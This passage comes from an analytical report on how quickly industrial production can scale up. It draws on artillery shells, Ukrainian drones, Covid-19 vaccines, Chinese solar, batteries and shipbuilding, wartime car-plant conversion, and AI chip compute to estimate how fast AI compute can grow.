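Adding US output to the European figures gives growth from roughly 470,000 shells in 2022 to 2.5 million in 2025, or 1.7x a year. Denain and Rivière report the same rate for the United States and the EU combined. More than four-fifths of the increase was European. If European plants made only two-thirds of the claimed 2 million shells, the combined rate would be about 1.6x a year.

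After the spring of 2024, Europe's private shell makers expanded faster than the government-controlled US industry, which few people had expected. The EU had just missed its goal of delivering a million shells to Ukraine by March 2024. Defense One's *The goal of 100K artillery shells per month is back in sight* (2024) contrasted the US government, which controls shell production, with European governments, which had to compete with foreign buyers and could not order private companies to expand.

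One possible reason is that the EU funded several inputs at once. Eunews (2024) reported that the EU was offering €500 million for 31 projects, including some to make enough explosives for at least 800,000 more shells a year and enough powder for 1.3 million. Europe also had more companies expanding at the same time, so a failure like the one at Mesquite would have mattered less.

The German company Rheinmetall opened a shell plant in Unterlüß, in northern Germany, in August 2025, 18 months after breaking ground. New US aircraft factories in the 1940s took the same time, on average, to produce their first plane. The Unterlüß plant made tens of thousands of shells for Ukraine in under a year and should be able to make 350,000 a year in 2027, according to a Ukrainian report, UNN's *Новий завод Rheinmetall вже передав Україні десятки тисяч 155-мм снарядів*. But Rheinmetall's planned shell factory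 in Ukraine faces closure after more than two and a half years without making a shell, according to GAU's *Rheinmetall’s planned 155 mm factory in Ukraine faces shutdown* (2026).

The European ramp may be starting to slow. In November 2026 Rheinmetall lowered its planned output from 1.5 million shells a year to about 1 million, according to Großwald's *Signal No. 199 · Rheinmetall’s shell plan* (2026). In the same month, France ordered the arms maker KNDS to raise one plant's output from 60,000 to 150,000 a year by 2029 (Großwald, *France Orders KNDS to Raise 155mm Shell Output to 150,000 a Year*, 2026). If that takes three years, the plant's output would grow about 1.4x a year from a small base.

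### Ukrainian drones

An FPV (first-person view) drone is a small four-propeller aircraft that a pilot steers using video from its camera. With an explosive attached, it becomes a guided weapon that costs around $500. Ukrainian forces had few of them in 2022. Denain and Rivière put production at over 2 million a year by the time of their 2026 study.

Ukrainian officials reported that monthly drone production capacity rose tenfold during 2024, from about 20,000 to about 200,000. The defense ministry bought more than 1.5 million drones that year and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025, though factories may have delivered a different number.

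These rates are far above the 1.32x a year that Denain and Rivière list for world FPV production. Growth of 1.32x a year means doubling every 30 months, which is close to their estimate for drones of all kinds. Their FPV figure therefore probably includes the much larger civilian market and is weak evidence of how fast Ukraine's own output grew.

Drone production could grow this quickly because nearly every part was on sale beforehand. Hobbyists had been racing similar drones for years, so Chinese factories were already making the motors, propellers, cameras, batteries and circuit boards in large numbers. A Ukrainian workshop could order these parts, screw them onto a frame, solder the connections and test the result. It needed workbenches and people who could learn the job quickly, but no forge or clean room.

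Drone production could also spread across many small sites. If one workshop makes 1,000 drones a month, another 50 like it can make 50,000 more, and none has to wait for the others. A shell plant needs a complete forging line before it can start. Drones also need less testing, because a faulty drone usually just misses, while a faulty shell can explode inside the gun and kill the crew.

The supply of explosives and imported parts limited Ukraine's drone production, and so did the government's budget. Ukrainian companies learned to make frames and circuit boards, and later some of the motors, but they still depended on China for most magnets and battery cells. China tightened its export controls on drone parts during the war, which forced some buyers to use middlemen. Ukrainian officials repeatedly said that the country's factories could make more drones than the state could afford.

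Output also overstates the number of useful weapons, because Russian jamming could make a radio model obsolete within months. Makers therefore kept changing their designs. Small workshops can change designs more easily than Ford could at Willow Run, because they have few specialized tools to replace.

### Covid-19 vaccines

Vaccine makers also expanded very fast, even though vaccines have to pass much stricter tests than drones. In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed to speed up the development and production of Covid-19 vaccines. Its goal was 300 million doses by January 2021.

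Companies normally wait for good trial results before paying for large-scale production, because most experimental vaccines fail. Warp Speed paid several companies to prepare factories and make doses while their trials were running. If the trials take eight months and preparing a factory takes another eight, doing both at once halves the wait. The government loses the money it spent on the factory if the vaccine fails.

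Pfizer, which developed its vaccine with the German company BioNTech, took no Warp Speed money for development. But in July 2020 the US government agreed to pay $1.95 billion for the first 100 million doses if regulators authorized the vaccine. Pfizer therefore bore the risk that the vaccine would fail, but knew it had a buyer if the vaccine was authorized.

Regulators authorized the Pfizer vaccine on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later, about seven months after Warp Speed began. By the end of the year the government had distributed only about 12 million doses in the United States, compared with its goal of 300 million by January. Warp Speed's approach still probably saved months.

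The table shows Moderna's deliveries, from its financial results, and the approximate number of doses from all makers injected worldwide. Injections lag behind production because doses take time to test, ship and use.

| Quarter | Moderna doses delivered, million | Doses injected worldwide, billion |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2020 | under 20 | 0.01 |
| January–March 2021 | 102 | 0.6 |
| April–June 2021 | 199 | 2.5 |
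| July–September 2021 | 208 | 3.2 |
| October–December 2021 | 297 | 2.9 |

Moderna's quarterly deliveries grew 2.9-fold between the first and last quarters of 2021, a rate of 4.2x a year. Pfizer and BioNTech made more than 3 billion doses in 2021. The fall in injections at the end of the year is weak evidence of a production limit, because many people in rich countries had already received their doses by then.

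Most of these Covid-19 vaccine doses came from existing plants. BioNTech agreed in September 2020 to buy a factory in Marburg, Germany, that had been making other biological drugs. The factory already had clean rooms and about 300 trained staff, and it made its first batch of the vaccine's active ingredient in February 2021, five months after the deal. Moderna had little large-scale capacity of its own, so it installed production lines at sites owned by the Swiss manufacturer Lonza.

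AstraZeneca relied even more on partners. It licensed its vaccine to the Serum Institute of India, already the world's largest vaccine maker by number of doses. Handing over production, known as technology transfer, means giving the new plant the recipe, training its staff and making trial batches. Both sides then check that the product matches the original. The transfer goes much faster when the staff have already made similar vaccines.

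The vaccine also required very little mRNA, the molecule that carries its instructions. Each adult Pfizer dose contained 30 micrograms, so 3 billion doses needed only about 90 kilograms. Two million artillery shells weigh about 90,000 tonnes. The full vaccine contains fats and liquid as well, and putting billions of doses into vials takes a lot of work. Still, a few converted rooms could make enough mRNA for a large share of the world, and no shell plant could supply shells on a comparable scale.

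Most of the shortages were of specialized supplies. Pfizer and Moderna needed unusual fats, called lipids, to carry the mRNA into cells, and before 2020 few companies made them in quantity. Many vaccine makers also ran short of filters and of the sterile plastic bags that line the tanks where they grow or mix ingredients. In November 2020 Pfizer halved its production forecast for that year to 50 million doses, partly because raw materials were arriving slowly.

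The US government gave its own vaccine program priority for these supplies. That helped American production but moved some of the shortage abroad. In early 2021 the Serum Institute complained that it could not get enough bags and filters from US suppliers. Priority ratings had caused a similar problem in 1941.

The worst failure was at Emergent BioSolutions' Baltimore plant, where the US government had reserved capacity in a deal worth about $628 million. The plant was making ingredients for both the Johnson & Johnson and the AstraZeneca vaccines. In early 2021 some of the AstraZeneca ingredient contaminated a Johnson & Johnson batch, ruining up to 15 million doses. Production stopped in April, and in June regulators told Johnson & Johnson to throw out about 60 million more doses.

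Congressional investigators concluded in 2022 that poor quality control at Emergent had led to the loss of nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine, about half of what Moderna delivered in 2021. The loss did relatively little harm to the US vaccination campaign because Pfizer and Moderna had enough doses to make up for it. The US government knowingly accepted some waste by paying for several vaccines at once, but this meant that a single bad plant could not stop the program.

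### What separated fast from slow

The table compares the three products. Its multipliers cover different periods, and the lags for individual plants have different starting points.

| Case | Growth | Annual multiplier | Lag to first output |
|---|---|---|---|
| US shells | 14,000 to 36,000 a month, February 2022 to March 2026 | 1.3x | over 40 months from order at Mesquite |
| European shells | 0.3 to 2 million a year, 2022 to 2025 | 1.9x | about 18 months from groundbreaking at Unterlüß |
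| Ukrainian FPV drones | 20,000 to 200,000 a month of capacity, 2024 | 10x | weeks for a new workshop |
| Moderna vaccine | 102 to 297 million doses a quarter, 2021 | 4.2x | about 7 months from the launch of Warp Speed |

Drone and vaccine production both started from a tiny base, which makes their growth rates look more impressive than they should. US shell production also started small, so a large base can't explain its slow growth.

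Spare capacity helps explain the vaccine ramp, because the makers could take over rooms, equipment and staff that had been making other drugs. The Army got a similar but much smaller gain from extra shifts at Scranton, and there was no large civilian industry making steel shell bodies that it could convert.

Civilian parts explain most of the drones' advantage. *Industrial Mobilization* (Cancian, Saxton and colleagues, 2020) found a similar pattern before the war, when it estimated how long the United States would take to replace its stocks of major weapons. Trucks and other systems with civilian counterparts appeared to be faster to replace than purely military ones. On average, replacement would take 13.8 years at the normal production rate and 8.4 years at the surge rate, so running the existing defense plants at the surge rate would raise output only about 1.6-fold.

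Certification slowed shells more than vaccines, even though vaccines faced stricter rules. Vaccine makers prepared production during the trials, and many used plants whose staff were accustomed to strict inspections. Mesquite and the Canadian plant had to get a new line working and prove its quality at the same time. Emergent's failure suggests that a building and a contract are not enough if the plant can't meet the standard.

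Firm orders probably mattered in every case, but their effect is harder to separate from that of other factors. The EU's defense commissioner warned in late 2024 that European governments were ordering too little and that companies would not expand without long-term contracts, according to Kyiv Independent's *EU to produce 2 million artillery shells in 2025*. The Pentagon has since tried to fix this for missiles with purchase commitments of up to seven years (CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?*). Such a commitment can persuade a company to build a plant sooner, but it would not have made the machines at Mesquite work.

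## China's expansion of solar, battery and shipbuilding capacity

China has raised the output of some goods at close to wartime rates in peacetime. Its battery output grew about 2.5x a year in 2021 and 2022, the same rate as US aircraft production by weight from 1940 to 1944. Its solar panel output quadrupled between 2020 and 2023. The government made land, loans and customers easier to get, but it did not ration metals or order car makers to switch products. Companies, many of them private, built the factories.

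### Output since 2020

The table shows Chinese output. Solar modules are measured by the power they can generate in full sun, and batteries by the energy they can store. The battery figures cover vehicles and grid storage but not phones or laptops.

| Year | Solar modules, GW | Annual multiplier | Batteries, GWh | Annual multiplier | Ships, million deadweight tons | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
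| 2020 | 125 | – | 83 | – | 38.5 | – |
| 2021 | 182 | 1.5x | 220 | 2.6x | 39.7 | 1.03x |
| 2022 | 289 | 1.6x | 546 | 2.5x | 37.9 | 0.95x |
| 2023 | 499 | 1.7x | 778 | 1.4x | 42.3 | 1.12x |
| 2024 | 627 (revised count) | 1.1x | 1,097 | 1.4x | 48.2 | 1.14x |
| 2025 | 575 | 0.9x | 1,756 | 1.6x | 53.7 | 1.11x |
| January–September 2026 | – | – | – | – | 58.1 | 1.5x |

The solar figures come from EnergyTrend for 2023 and TaiyangNews' *China Solar PV News Snippets* for 2025. The solar industry association revised its count between those years, so the 2024 multiplier uses the 13.5% growth on the older count, from pv magazine's *China deploys 277.57 GW of solar in 2024* (2025). The latest battery figure comes from Battery-Tech's *China’s EV Battery Installations Up 40.4% to 769.7 GWh in 2025*. The ship figures come from Statista's *Annual completed ship tonnage of the shipbuilding industry in China*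 for 2021, Xinhua's *China's shipbuilding sector maintains global lead in 2025* (2026) for 2025, and Global Times' *Shipbuilding industry is defined by both competition and cooperation* (2026) for 2026. The other figures come from the yearly statistics of Chinese ministries and industry associations, or were calculated from the growth rates they published.

Battery output grew an average of 1.8x a year over the five years, longer than the American aircraft ramp lasted. Solar output grew 1.6x a year for three years, then slowed sharply, and in 2025 it fell by either 1% or 8%. The two percentages come from different estimates by the same association, both of which imply output of about 627 GW in 2024. The 1% fall is based on the earlier estimate, 620 GW for 2025, which is given in IEA PVPS's *China 2025 Country Update*.

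Growth in watts also overstates growth in physical material. Solar cells needed 5.6 grams of purified silicon per watt in 2015 and about 2 grams in 2024, according to *Trends in Photovoltaic Applications 2025*, a report by the International Energy Agency's research program IEA PVPS. Better chip design similarly makes AI compute grow faster than the physical material used to produce it.

Chinese shipyards grew fastest between 2006 and 2010, when annual completions rose from 14.5 million to 65.6 million deadweight tons, an average of 1.46x a year. Output peaked at 76.7 million tons in 2011 and had almost halved by 2014. If yards keep up the pace of early 2026 for the rest of the year, they will complete about 77 million tons, roughly the same as in 2011.

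In 2025, China made 83% of the world's solar modules, down from 86% in 2024, and 56% of the world's ships by tonnage. By most estimates it makes more than three-quarters of the world's battery cells, but the exact share is hard to calculate. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *Global lithium ion battery demand rose 29% in 2025* puts world demand at 1,590 GWh, less than Chinese output alone, so the demand and output figures probably measure different things.

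### Loans, land and guaranteed buyers

China's government named shipbuilding a strategic industry in its five-year plan for 2006 to 2010. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025), in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, describe the support that followed. Shipyards got cheap long-term loans and could deduct the cost of equipment from taxable income sooner, a concession American aircraft companies had won in 1940. State-directed banks lent to ship buyers, and subsidized steelmakers supplied cheap plate. New yards could get faster licenses and coastal land at below-market prices.

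Much of the push came from local governments. Twelve provinces named shipbuilding a strategic or pillar industry in the first of these plans and sixteen in the next, and Jiangsu province set up special banks to finance its yards. Local officials' promotions often depended on output and revenue, so each province had a reason to build its own yards even if the country already had enough. Chinese yards passed the national target for 2010, 15 million deadweight tons a year, in 2007, and in 2010 they built more than four times the target.

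For solar power, guaranteed demand was probably more important. Grid companies bought solar electricity at prices set in advance, and provinces had to meet quotas for renewable power. Since April 2022 new buildings have had to include solar panels, according to IEA PVPS (2025). Credit also helped, as Chinese issuers sold 840 billion yuan of green bonds in 2023 and about 45% of the money went to clean energy.

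Developers rushed to finish solar projects before fixed prices ended in June 2025. They installed 93 GW that May but only 13 GW in October, according to TaiyangNews' *China installed over 315 GW AC new solar PV capacity in 2025* (2026). PV Tech's *China’s PV industry mid-2025 review* (2025) reports that module output grew 14% in the first half of the year. Output then fell enough in the second half that the full-year total declined. Installations still set an annual record in 2025, but TaiyangNews' *CPIA* reports that the industry association expects them to fall by 24 to 43% in 2026.

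China's battery makers had a protected market while they were still small. From 2015 to 2019, buyers of electric cars could get a subsidy only if the battery came from a Chinese company, according to *Why China Succeeds* (2026), which strongly favors Chinese industrial policy. The rule shut out Korean and Japanese rivals, which had more experience at the time.

China's solar, battery and shipbuilding industries are well known partly because they succeeded. *Industrial Policy* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2024) compared shipbuilding programs in several countries and found mixed results, sometimes even for growth. A forecaster who looks only at Chinese solar panels and batteries will overestimate what state support usually achieves.

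### Factories in under a year

Chinese companies can also build factories quickly. According to Denain and Rivière, a new factory in China usually takes 10 to 12 months, or a minimum of 6 to 9 months if money is no constraint. Tesla's Shanghai plant reached trial production in 8 months, less than half the time it took to start up Willow Run or Rheinmetall's German shell plant.

The Shanghai plant had several advantages. Tesla was already making the same car in California, so it did not have to work out a new design and a new factory at once. The city helped it get permits quickly, and Chinese state banks lent much of the money. Trial production is also well short of full output.

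A shorter building time can raise the growth rate as well as shorten the lag. An industry that doubles its capacity with each round of building, and starts a new round when the last one ends, grows 2x a year with 12-month rounds but only 1.4x a year with 24-month rounds.

Nearby suppliers save time too, because their engineers can come the same day when a new line has a problem. When the battery maker CATL started in the city of Ningde in 2011, the city had no makers of the main battery materials. Local officials and leading companies brought them in, according to the Fujian provincial government (2026), and the city's battery cluster produced more than 300 billion yuan ($43 billion) of goods in 2025. Denain and Rivière similarly say that Chinese suppliers and customers of precision gearboxes for robots can improve designs faster than their scattered Japanese rivals because they are close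 together.

Gearboxes are easier to make than chips because they require micrometer rather than nanometer precision and don't need clean rooms, so estimates of 6 to 12 months should not be applied to fabs.

### What the shipbuilding subsidies achieved

The shipbuilding study by Barwick and colleagues is among the most detailed attempts to measure what this kind of support achieves. It uses quarterly records of orders and deliveries at 266 Chinese, 108 Japanese and 46 South Korean yards from 1998 to early 2014, along with yearly accounts for the Chinese yards.

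The Chinese government did not publish its subsidies, so the economists inferred them by estimating what it cost yards to build ships, expand and enter the industry before and after the policy began. If yards expanded in conditions that would previously have made expansion unprofitable, the economists counted the implied drop in cost as a subsidy. They then simulated the world shipbuilding industry with and without the subsidies.

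Government support for Chinese shipyards from 2006 to 2013 was worth an estimated 624 billion yuan ($91 billion), almost half of the yards' revenue over the period. About 431 billion yuan of this helped new yards enter the industry, 156 billion lowered the cost of building ships, and 37 billion supported investment by existing yards.

| 2006 to 2013 | With subsidies | Without subsidies (simulated) |
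|---|---|---|
| Investment, billion yuan | 80 | 33 |
| New Chinese yards | 143 | 64 |

China's shipbuilding subsidies raised its share of the world market by 42%, but only 30% of the extra output added to the world total. The rest replaced ships that Japanese and South Korean yards would have built. One country's production can therefore grow much faster than the world's, so a forecast of total AI compute needs the world growth rate.

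Over the long run, Chinese shipbuilders gained only 18 yuan in profit for every 100 yuan of subsidy. The entry subsidies attracted many small, inefficient yards. When orders fell sharply after the 2008 financial crisis, these yards still had to pay for managers, land and maintenance. The number of active yards fell by almost half between 2009 and 2020.

In simulations with equal spending on production and investment subsidies, the return was 38% during the boom of 2006 to 2008 and 70% during the slump that followed. Yards are nearly full in a boom, so each extra ship costs more. In practice, the government spent 90% of the subsidy money during the boom. AI chip makers are in a boom now, so government spending to expand chip production may also achieve less than it would in a slump.

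The profit figure leaves out some benefits. Barwick and colleagues roughly estimate that the extra ships cut freight rates by 6% and raised China's trade by $144 billion a year, though China's gain would be only a fraction of that. A government that mainly wants ships may also care little about the yards' profits.

The study's main weakness is that its method could count any unexplained fall in Chinese costs after 2006 as a subsidy. This is probably not a large problem, because the estimate held up when the economists allowed for a general trend in costs and when they left out the newest yards. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports that an earlier study by Kalouptsidi also found a large effect, estimating that China's shipbuilding industry would have been half as large without subsidies.

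The earlier of the two studies found that shipyards' costs fell with experience, as they did for Liberty ships, but the later one found no sign of this. Most of the ships were bulk carriers and tankers, which shipbuilders have known how to build for decades, so there may have been little left to learn.

### Idle factories and falling prices

Solar makers have repeated the shipyards' experience on a larger scale. More than 70 companies from other industries entered the business in 2022 alone, according to *三年“血战”落幕，光伏行至关键隘口！* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. By 2025 Chinese factories could make 1,089 GW of modules a year, almost twice their output.

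The price of purified silicon fell from 190 yuan a kilogram at the start of 2023 to as little as 32, a drop of 83%, and the price of the most common type of solar module fell by 66%. By 2024 modules were selling for less than they cost to make. IEA PVPS (2026) puts the manufacturers' cumulative losses at nearly $5 billion. The large listed companies lost over 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) more in the first half of 2026 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *Top Chinese PV players' combined deficit tops RMB10 billion in H1 2026*).

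The government has been trying to stop the price war since 2024, when it tightened its rules on new solar factories. More measures followed.

- In 2025 it pushed factories to cut production, which raised prices by 48% between September and October, according to an analysis by Wood Mackenzie in PV Tech's *The PV Review, 2025* (2025).
- In April 2026 it ended a tax rebate on exported modules.
- In August eight makers of purified silicon promised not to sell below cost, as reported by Zhang (2026), in *Eight major polysilicon producers in China pledge to avoid below-cost sales*.
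- In September new standards on energy use and cost accounting followed, according to Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026).

These measures have had limited success so far. China's module capacity fell by 6% in 2025, but an industry expert quoted by Huxiu expected silicon makers to have capacity for 3.5 million tons in 2026 and to produce at most 1.25 million. The local support that helped the industry grow now makes it hard to shrink, because local governments and banks keep weak factories open to protect economic growth and avoid bad loans. Many companies also expect demand to recover, and each would rather wait for a rival to close.

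Still, idle factories are useful in an emergency. If demand for solar panels suddenly doubled, existing factories could probably meet most of it. AI chip makers have no comparable spare capacity in memory or advanced packaging.

Solar's problems may spread to battery makers. *China's solar slump deepens, raising warning signs for energy storage* (Huang, 2026) reports that investors are watching for signs of this in energy storage and electric vehicles. But the IEA reports that demand for storage batteries has grown faster than expected, which helped push up the price of lithium.

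Chinese shipyards now hold orders equal to about 4.2 years of work, compared with 1.9 years in South Korea (MarineLink, *Global Shipyard Orderbook Up 13%, China Dominates*, 2026). Some are taking orders for delivery close to 2030 (Zou, *China Dominates as Global Shipbuilding Orderbook Hits Record*, 2026). Completions grew 1.5x in the first nine months of 2026, so the industry can still expand quickly two decades after the subsidies began, though some of that growth may come from reopening yards that closed in the slump.

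### Why chips grew more slowly

China's chip industry has also had heavy state funding but has grown much more slowly. The main national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The total of 687 billion yuan (about $95 billion) is similar to the estimated shipbuilding subsidies, but the two are not directly comparable because the fund buys shares in companies.

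SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, increased its monthly capacity from about 520,000 200 mm-equivalent wafers at the end of 2020 to 1.06 million at the end of 2025, or about 15% a year. China's battery output grew 21-fold over the same five years.

SMIC's most advanced manufacturing process has stayed several years behind TSMC's. Chipmakers name each generation of process in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer generations.

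| Process generation | TSMC volume production | SMIC first production | Gap, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 2011 | 2015 | 4 |
| 16 or 14 nm | 2015 | 2019 | 4 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2021 (simple chips) to 2023 (phones) | 3–5 |
| 5 nm class | 2020 | 2025 | 5 |

The last gap is larger than it looks, because SMIC's version packs in fewer transistors than TSMC's. SMIC also makes far fewer advanced chips. In June 2025 a US official told Congress that Huawei, whose AI chips SMIC makes, would produce at most 200,000 of them that year. Press reports suggested about 300,000, with plans to double output in 2026. Even 300,000 would have been about 2% of the AI computing power sold worldwide in 2025, and doubling from such a small base is weak evidence of how fast a large industry could grow.

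Export controls explain part of this. The United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020 and restricted sales of advanced chipmaking tools to China in 2022, and China has never been able to buy EUV machines. Without them, SMIC has to print the finest patterns in several passes on older machines, which takes more machine time per wafer and creates more chances for defects. In early 2025, about 40% of Huawei's best AI chips reportedly came off the production line working, up from 20% a year before.

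But SMIC was already four years behind when it could still buy most tools freely. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips without EUV, so the lack of EUV can't fully explain SMIC's low yields at that generation, and experience probably matters a lot too. Most of SMIC's capacity makes older chips, which the controls affect much less, yet its total capacity grew far more slowly than solar or battery output.

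The difficulty and cost of the technology therefore probably explain most of the difference in growth between chips and solar panels. Export controls probably explain more of the shortfall in advanced chips, especially at 5 nm, where TSMC relied on EUV. Their effect is hard to measure because they also brought SMIC more state money and more Chinese customers. Without the controls, Huawei would probably still be buying its best chips from TSMC, and China's own advanced production might be smaller.

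## Converting car plants in 1942 and chip production today

Adding advanced chip capacity is slow even when a government pays for it. Converting existing factories is usually quicker, but once a country has stopped making cars, it has no more car plants to convert.

### The end of civilian car production

The American car industry was a large reserve of manufacturing capacity for war production. In 1937 the aircraft made in the United States were worth only 3.5% as much as the cars. The government stopped the sale of new cars to the public at the start of 1942, and civilian production ended that February. Car output fell from about 3.8 million in 1941 to 223,000 in 1942 and 139 in 1943.

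Car makers switched to making trucks, tanks, guns and aircraft parts. They built about 56% of the roughly 800,000 aircraft engines the country produced during the war. Chrysler also made nose sections for the B-29 bomber, and General Motors' refrigerator subsidiary, Frigidaire, made propellers.

Conversion was fastest when the new product resembled the old one. Cadillac's Detroit plant made its first light tank about two months after its last car. The tank used two Cadillac car engines and Cadillac's automatic transmission, and engineers had tested the combination in 1941.

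Contrary to popular belief, car lines mostly did not switch to making bombers. Ford was the only car maker to deliver complete planes in quantity, and it built them at Willow Run, a new plant. It made about 6,800, roughly 2% of the wartime total, though a larger share by weight.

In December 1940 the union leader Walter Reuther proposed using idle capacity in car plants to build 500 fighters a day. The entire US aircraft industry peaked at about 290 planes a day, more than three years later. Reuther's figure was probably far too optimistic, though this doesn't prove his plan would have failed, because the government never tried it.

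### What car makers could reuse

Ford had only about 10% of the tools it needed when it prepared to make Pratt & Whitney aircraft engines at its Rouge works near Detroit. A Ford car engine of the 1930s produced about 85 horsepower and weighed almost 7 pounds per horsepower, while an aircraft engine produced 1,000 to 2,000 horsepower and weighed 1 to 2 pounds per horsepower. Making parts that light and strong took much more cutting, to much tighter tolerances. Many car tools also couldn't be reused, because toolmakers had designed them to make one part of one engine.

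The work also needed far more checking. Ford's engineers at first thought Pratt & Whitney's standards were excessive, but changed their minds as they studied the engines. About 3,000 of the 15,500 workers at one Ford engine plant were inspectors.

Buildings were easier to reuse than tools, at least for engines and parts. Machinery made up about two-thirds of the cost of a new engine plant, so a company that already had a suitable building and a tenth of the tools would have saved about 40% of that cost. It would have saved little time, because it would still have had to wait for the special machinery. Even the buildings were a poor fit for complete bombers, because a B-24's wings spanned 110 feet and few car plants had a clear space that wide.

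The car industry's managers and suppliers probably transferred best to war production. Car companies knew how to organize thousands of workers and buy parts from hundreds of firms, experience that aircraft companies lacked. Much of their contribution came from running new government-owned plants, such as Studebaker's engine factories, rather than converting their own.

### How AI compute grows faster than wafer output

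A chip production line can switch products much more easily. If two chips use the same manufacturing process, a fab can print one instead of the other by changing the masks, the patterned plates that carry the design. This makes it possible for AI compute to grow much faster than chip production as a whole:

AI compute made per year = leading-edge wafers × share going to AI × working chips per wafer × performance per chip

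Conversion raises the share going to AI. The table applies the formula to 2024 and 2025. The wafer figures and AI's share come from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which counts wafers from the 5 nm and 3 nm generations. The figures for new compute are calculated from Epoch AI's estimates of total sales by the end of 2025 and growth during that year.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers, million | 2.50 | 3.83 | 1.5x |
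| Share going to AI chips | 7.1% | about 10% | 1.4x |
| Wafers for AI chips | 177,000 | 383,000 | 2.2x |
| H100-equivalents per AI wafer | 28 | 35 | 1.25x |
| New AI compute, million H100-equivalents | 4.9 | 13.3 | 2.7x |

The row for H100-equivalents per wafer combines the last two factors in the formula because they often move in opposite directions. Nvidia's H100 uses one large die (a piece of silicon cut from the wafer), while its B200 uses two of about the same size, so a wafer yields about half as many B200s. But each B200 performs 2.3 to 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second, so compute per wafer rises by 15 to 25%.

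If AI's share had stayed at 7.1%, new AI compute would have grown about 1.9x in 2025 instead of 2.7x, doubling in about 13 months instead of 8. Growth should slow to roughly that rate when conversion runs out, unless wafer output or chip design improves faster.

These figures are rough. Epoch AI estimates the number of wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue by a fixed price per wafer, so a price rise would look like extra output. Its published estimates of AI's share in 2025 range from about 10% to 12%, the figure in *AI chip supply chain constraints*. Compute per wafer is calculated from the other rows, so any errors in those rows carry over to it. It also doesn't account for wafers that had not yet become finished chips.

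AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario about rapid AI progress, projected that AI compute would grow 1.65x a year from making more chips and 1.35x a year from making them more efficient. In 2025, production grew faster than projected, while efficiency improved somewhat less.

### The latest growth figures

The best current estimate is still that AI compute sold per quarter grows 2.5x a year. Epoch AI found some signs of a further slowdown in 2026, but they were not statistically significant. Growth may also have dipped because buyers were between chip generations, since Nvidia had not reported any sales of its new Rubin chips by July.

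Epoch AI's *AI chip production* reports that total computing capacity has grown 3.3x a year since 2022, but that period includes the surge of 2023. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6x in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6x. Counting H100-equivalents may therefore understate how quickly chips are becoming more useful for running agents.

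### How much capacity is left to take

How much more AI can expand depends on which capacity is counted. The table shows how much AI's use of each type of capacity could grow if AI took all of it and the total stayed the same.

| Capacity | AI's share | Maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 nm and 3 nm wafers, 2025 | about 10% | 10x |
| EUV layer passes, 2025 | 20–25% | 4–5x |
| TSMC's 3 nm wafers, 2026 | just under 60% | 1.7x |
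| TSMC's 3 nm wafers, 2027 (forecast) | 86% | 1.2x |
| TSMC's advanced packaging, 2025 | 87% | 1.15x |
| High-bandwidth memory, 2025 | about 90% | 1.1x |

The EUV estimate comes from *The Binding Constraint* (2026), a press release from the energy analytics company Enverus. A layer pass is one exposure of one wafer layer on an EUV machine. AI's share of passes is probably higher than its share of wafers because Enverus counts the whole "AI ecosystem", which seems to include more than AI processors.

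The 3 nm figures come from *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis. They include the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI servers, which Epoch AI leaves out. Still, the jump from 10% is too large for this difference alone to explain. TSMC could make 160,000 to 175,000 of these wafers a month (about 2 million a year) in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026). Just under 60% of that yearly total is more than a million wafers, around three times as many as Epoch AI counted for all AI chips in 2025.

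If total leading-edge output grows 1.5x again in 2026, AI's 3 nm chips alone would take about a fifth of it. AI's share could then grow at most 5x more, not 10x. If it kept growing 1.4x a year, as it did in 2025, it would reach 100% in less than five years. Its growth would probably stop sooner, because AI servers also need other leading-edge chips and people will keep buying some phones.

Enverus expects AI's share of EUV passes to reach only about 30% by 2030, with most growth coming from new machines. Chiam and colleagues' figures suggest a much faster shift. Both could be right if phone makers move to 2 nm while AI takes over 3 nm, but the Enverus forecast looks low given how much AI's use of 3 nm is growing in 2026.

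Switching phone chip production to AI would add less capacity than it might seem. Chiam and colleagues estimate smartphone use of 3 nm wafers at 437,000 in 2026. They calculate that switching a quarter of these wafers to AI would produce about 0.7 million more Rubin chips or 1.5 million more of Google's TPUv7 chips. At that rate, switching all of them would produce about 6 million TPUv7s, equivalent to about 14 million H100s.

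That is about as much AI compute as the world added in 2025. If additions grow 2.5x in 2026, to around 33 million, the phone wafers would raise that year's total by only about 40%. At the current growth rate, AI chip makers would reach the same level four or five months later without taking any phone wafers. Phones also use 5 nm and 2 nm wafers, so a complete ban would free more, but the gain would still be one-time.

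### Switching between processes

A chip design works only on the manufacturing process it was made for, and moving it to another can take a year or more. Most AI chips in 2025 used the 5 nm generation, so their makers could not take over a 3 nm line from Apple without redesigning the chips. In 2026 Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 all use 3 nm, which helps explain why AI's share of 3 nm production has risen steeply.

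Once the design is ready, a switch can raise AI chip sales within about six months. A wafer takes around three months to process, and Epoch AI assumes that the finished chip goes on sale about 10 weeks after that. By comparison, American engine plants took an average of 23 months to reach full operation.

Fabs can also reuse their machines better than car makers could. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company was converting 5 nm tools to 3 nm and sharing capacity between its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines. But Nvidia's Blackwell chips use the 5 nm generation, and Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwells than Rubins in 2026. Some of this conversion therefore takes capacity from one AI chip to make another, which reduces the benefit to AI.

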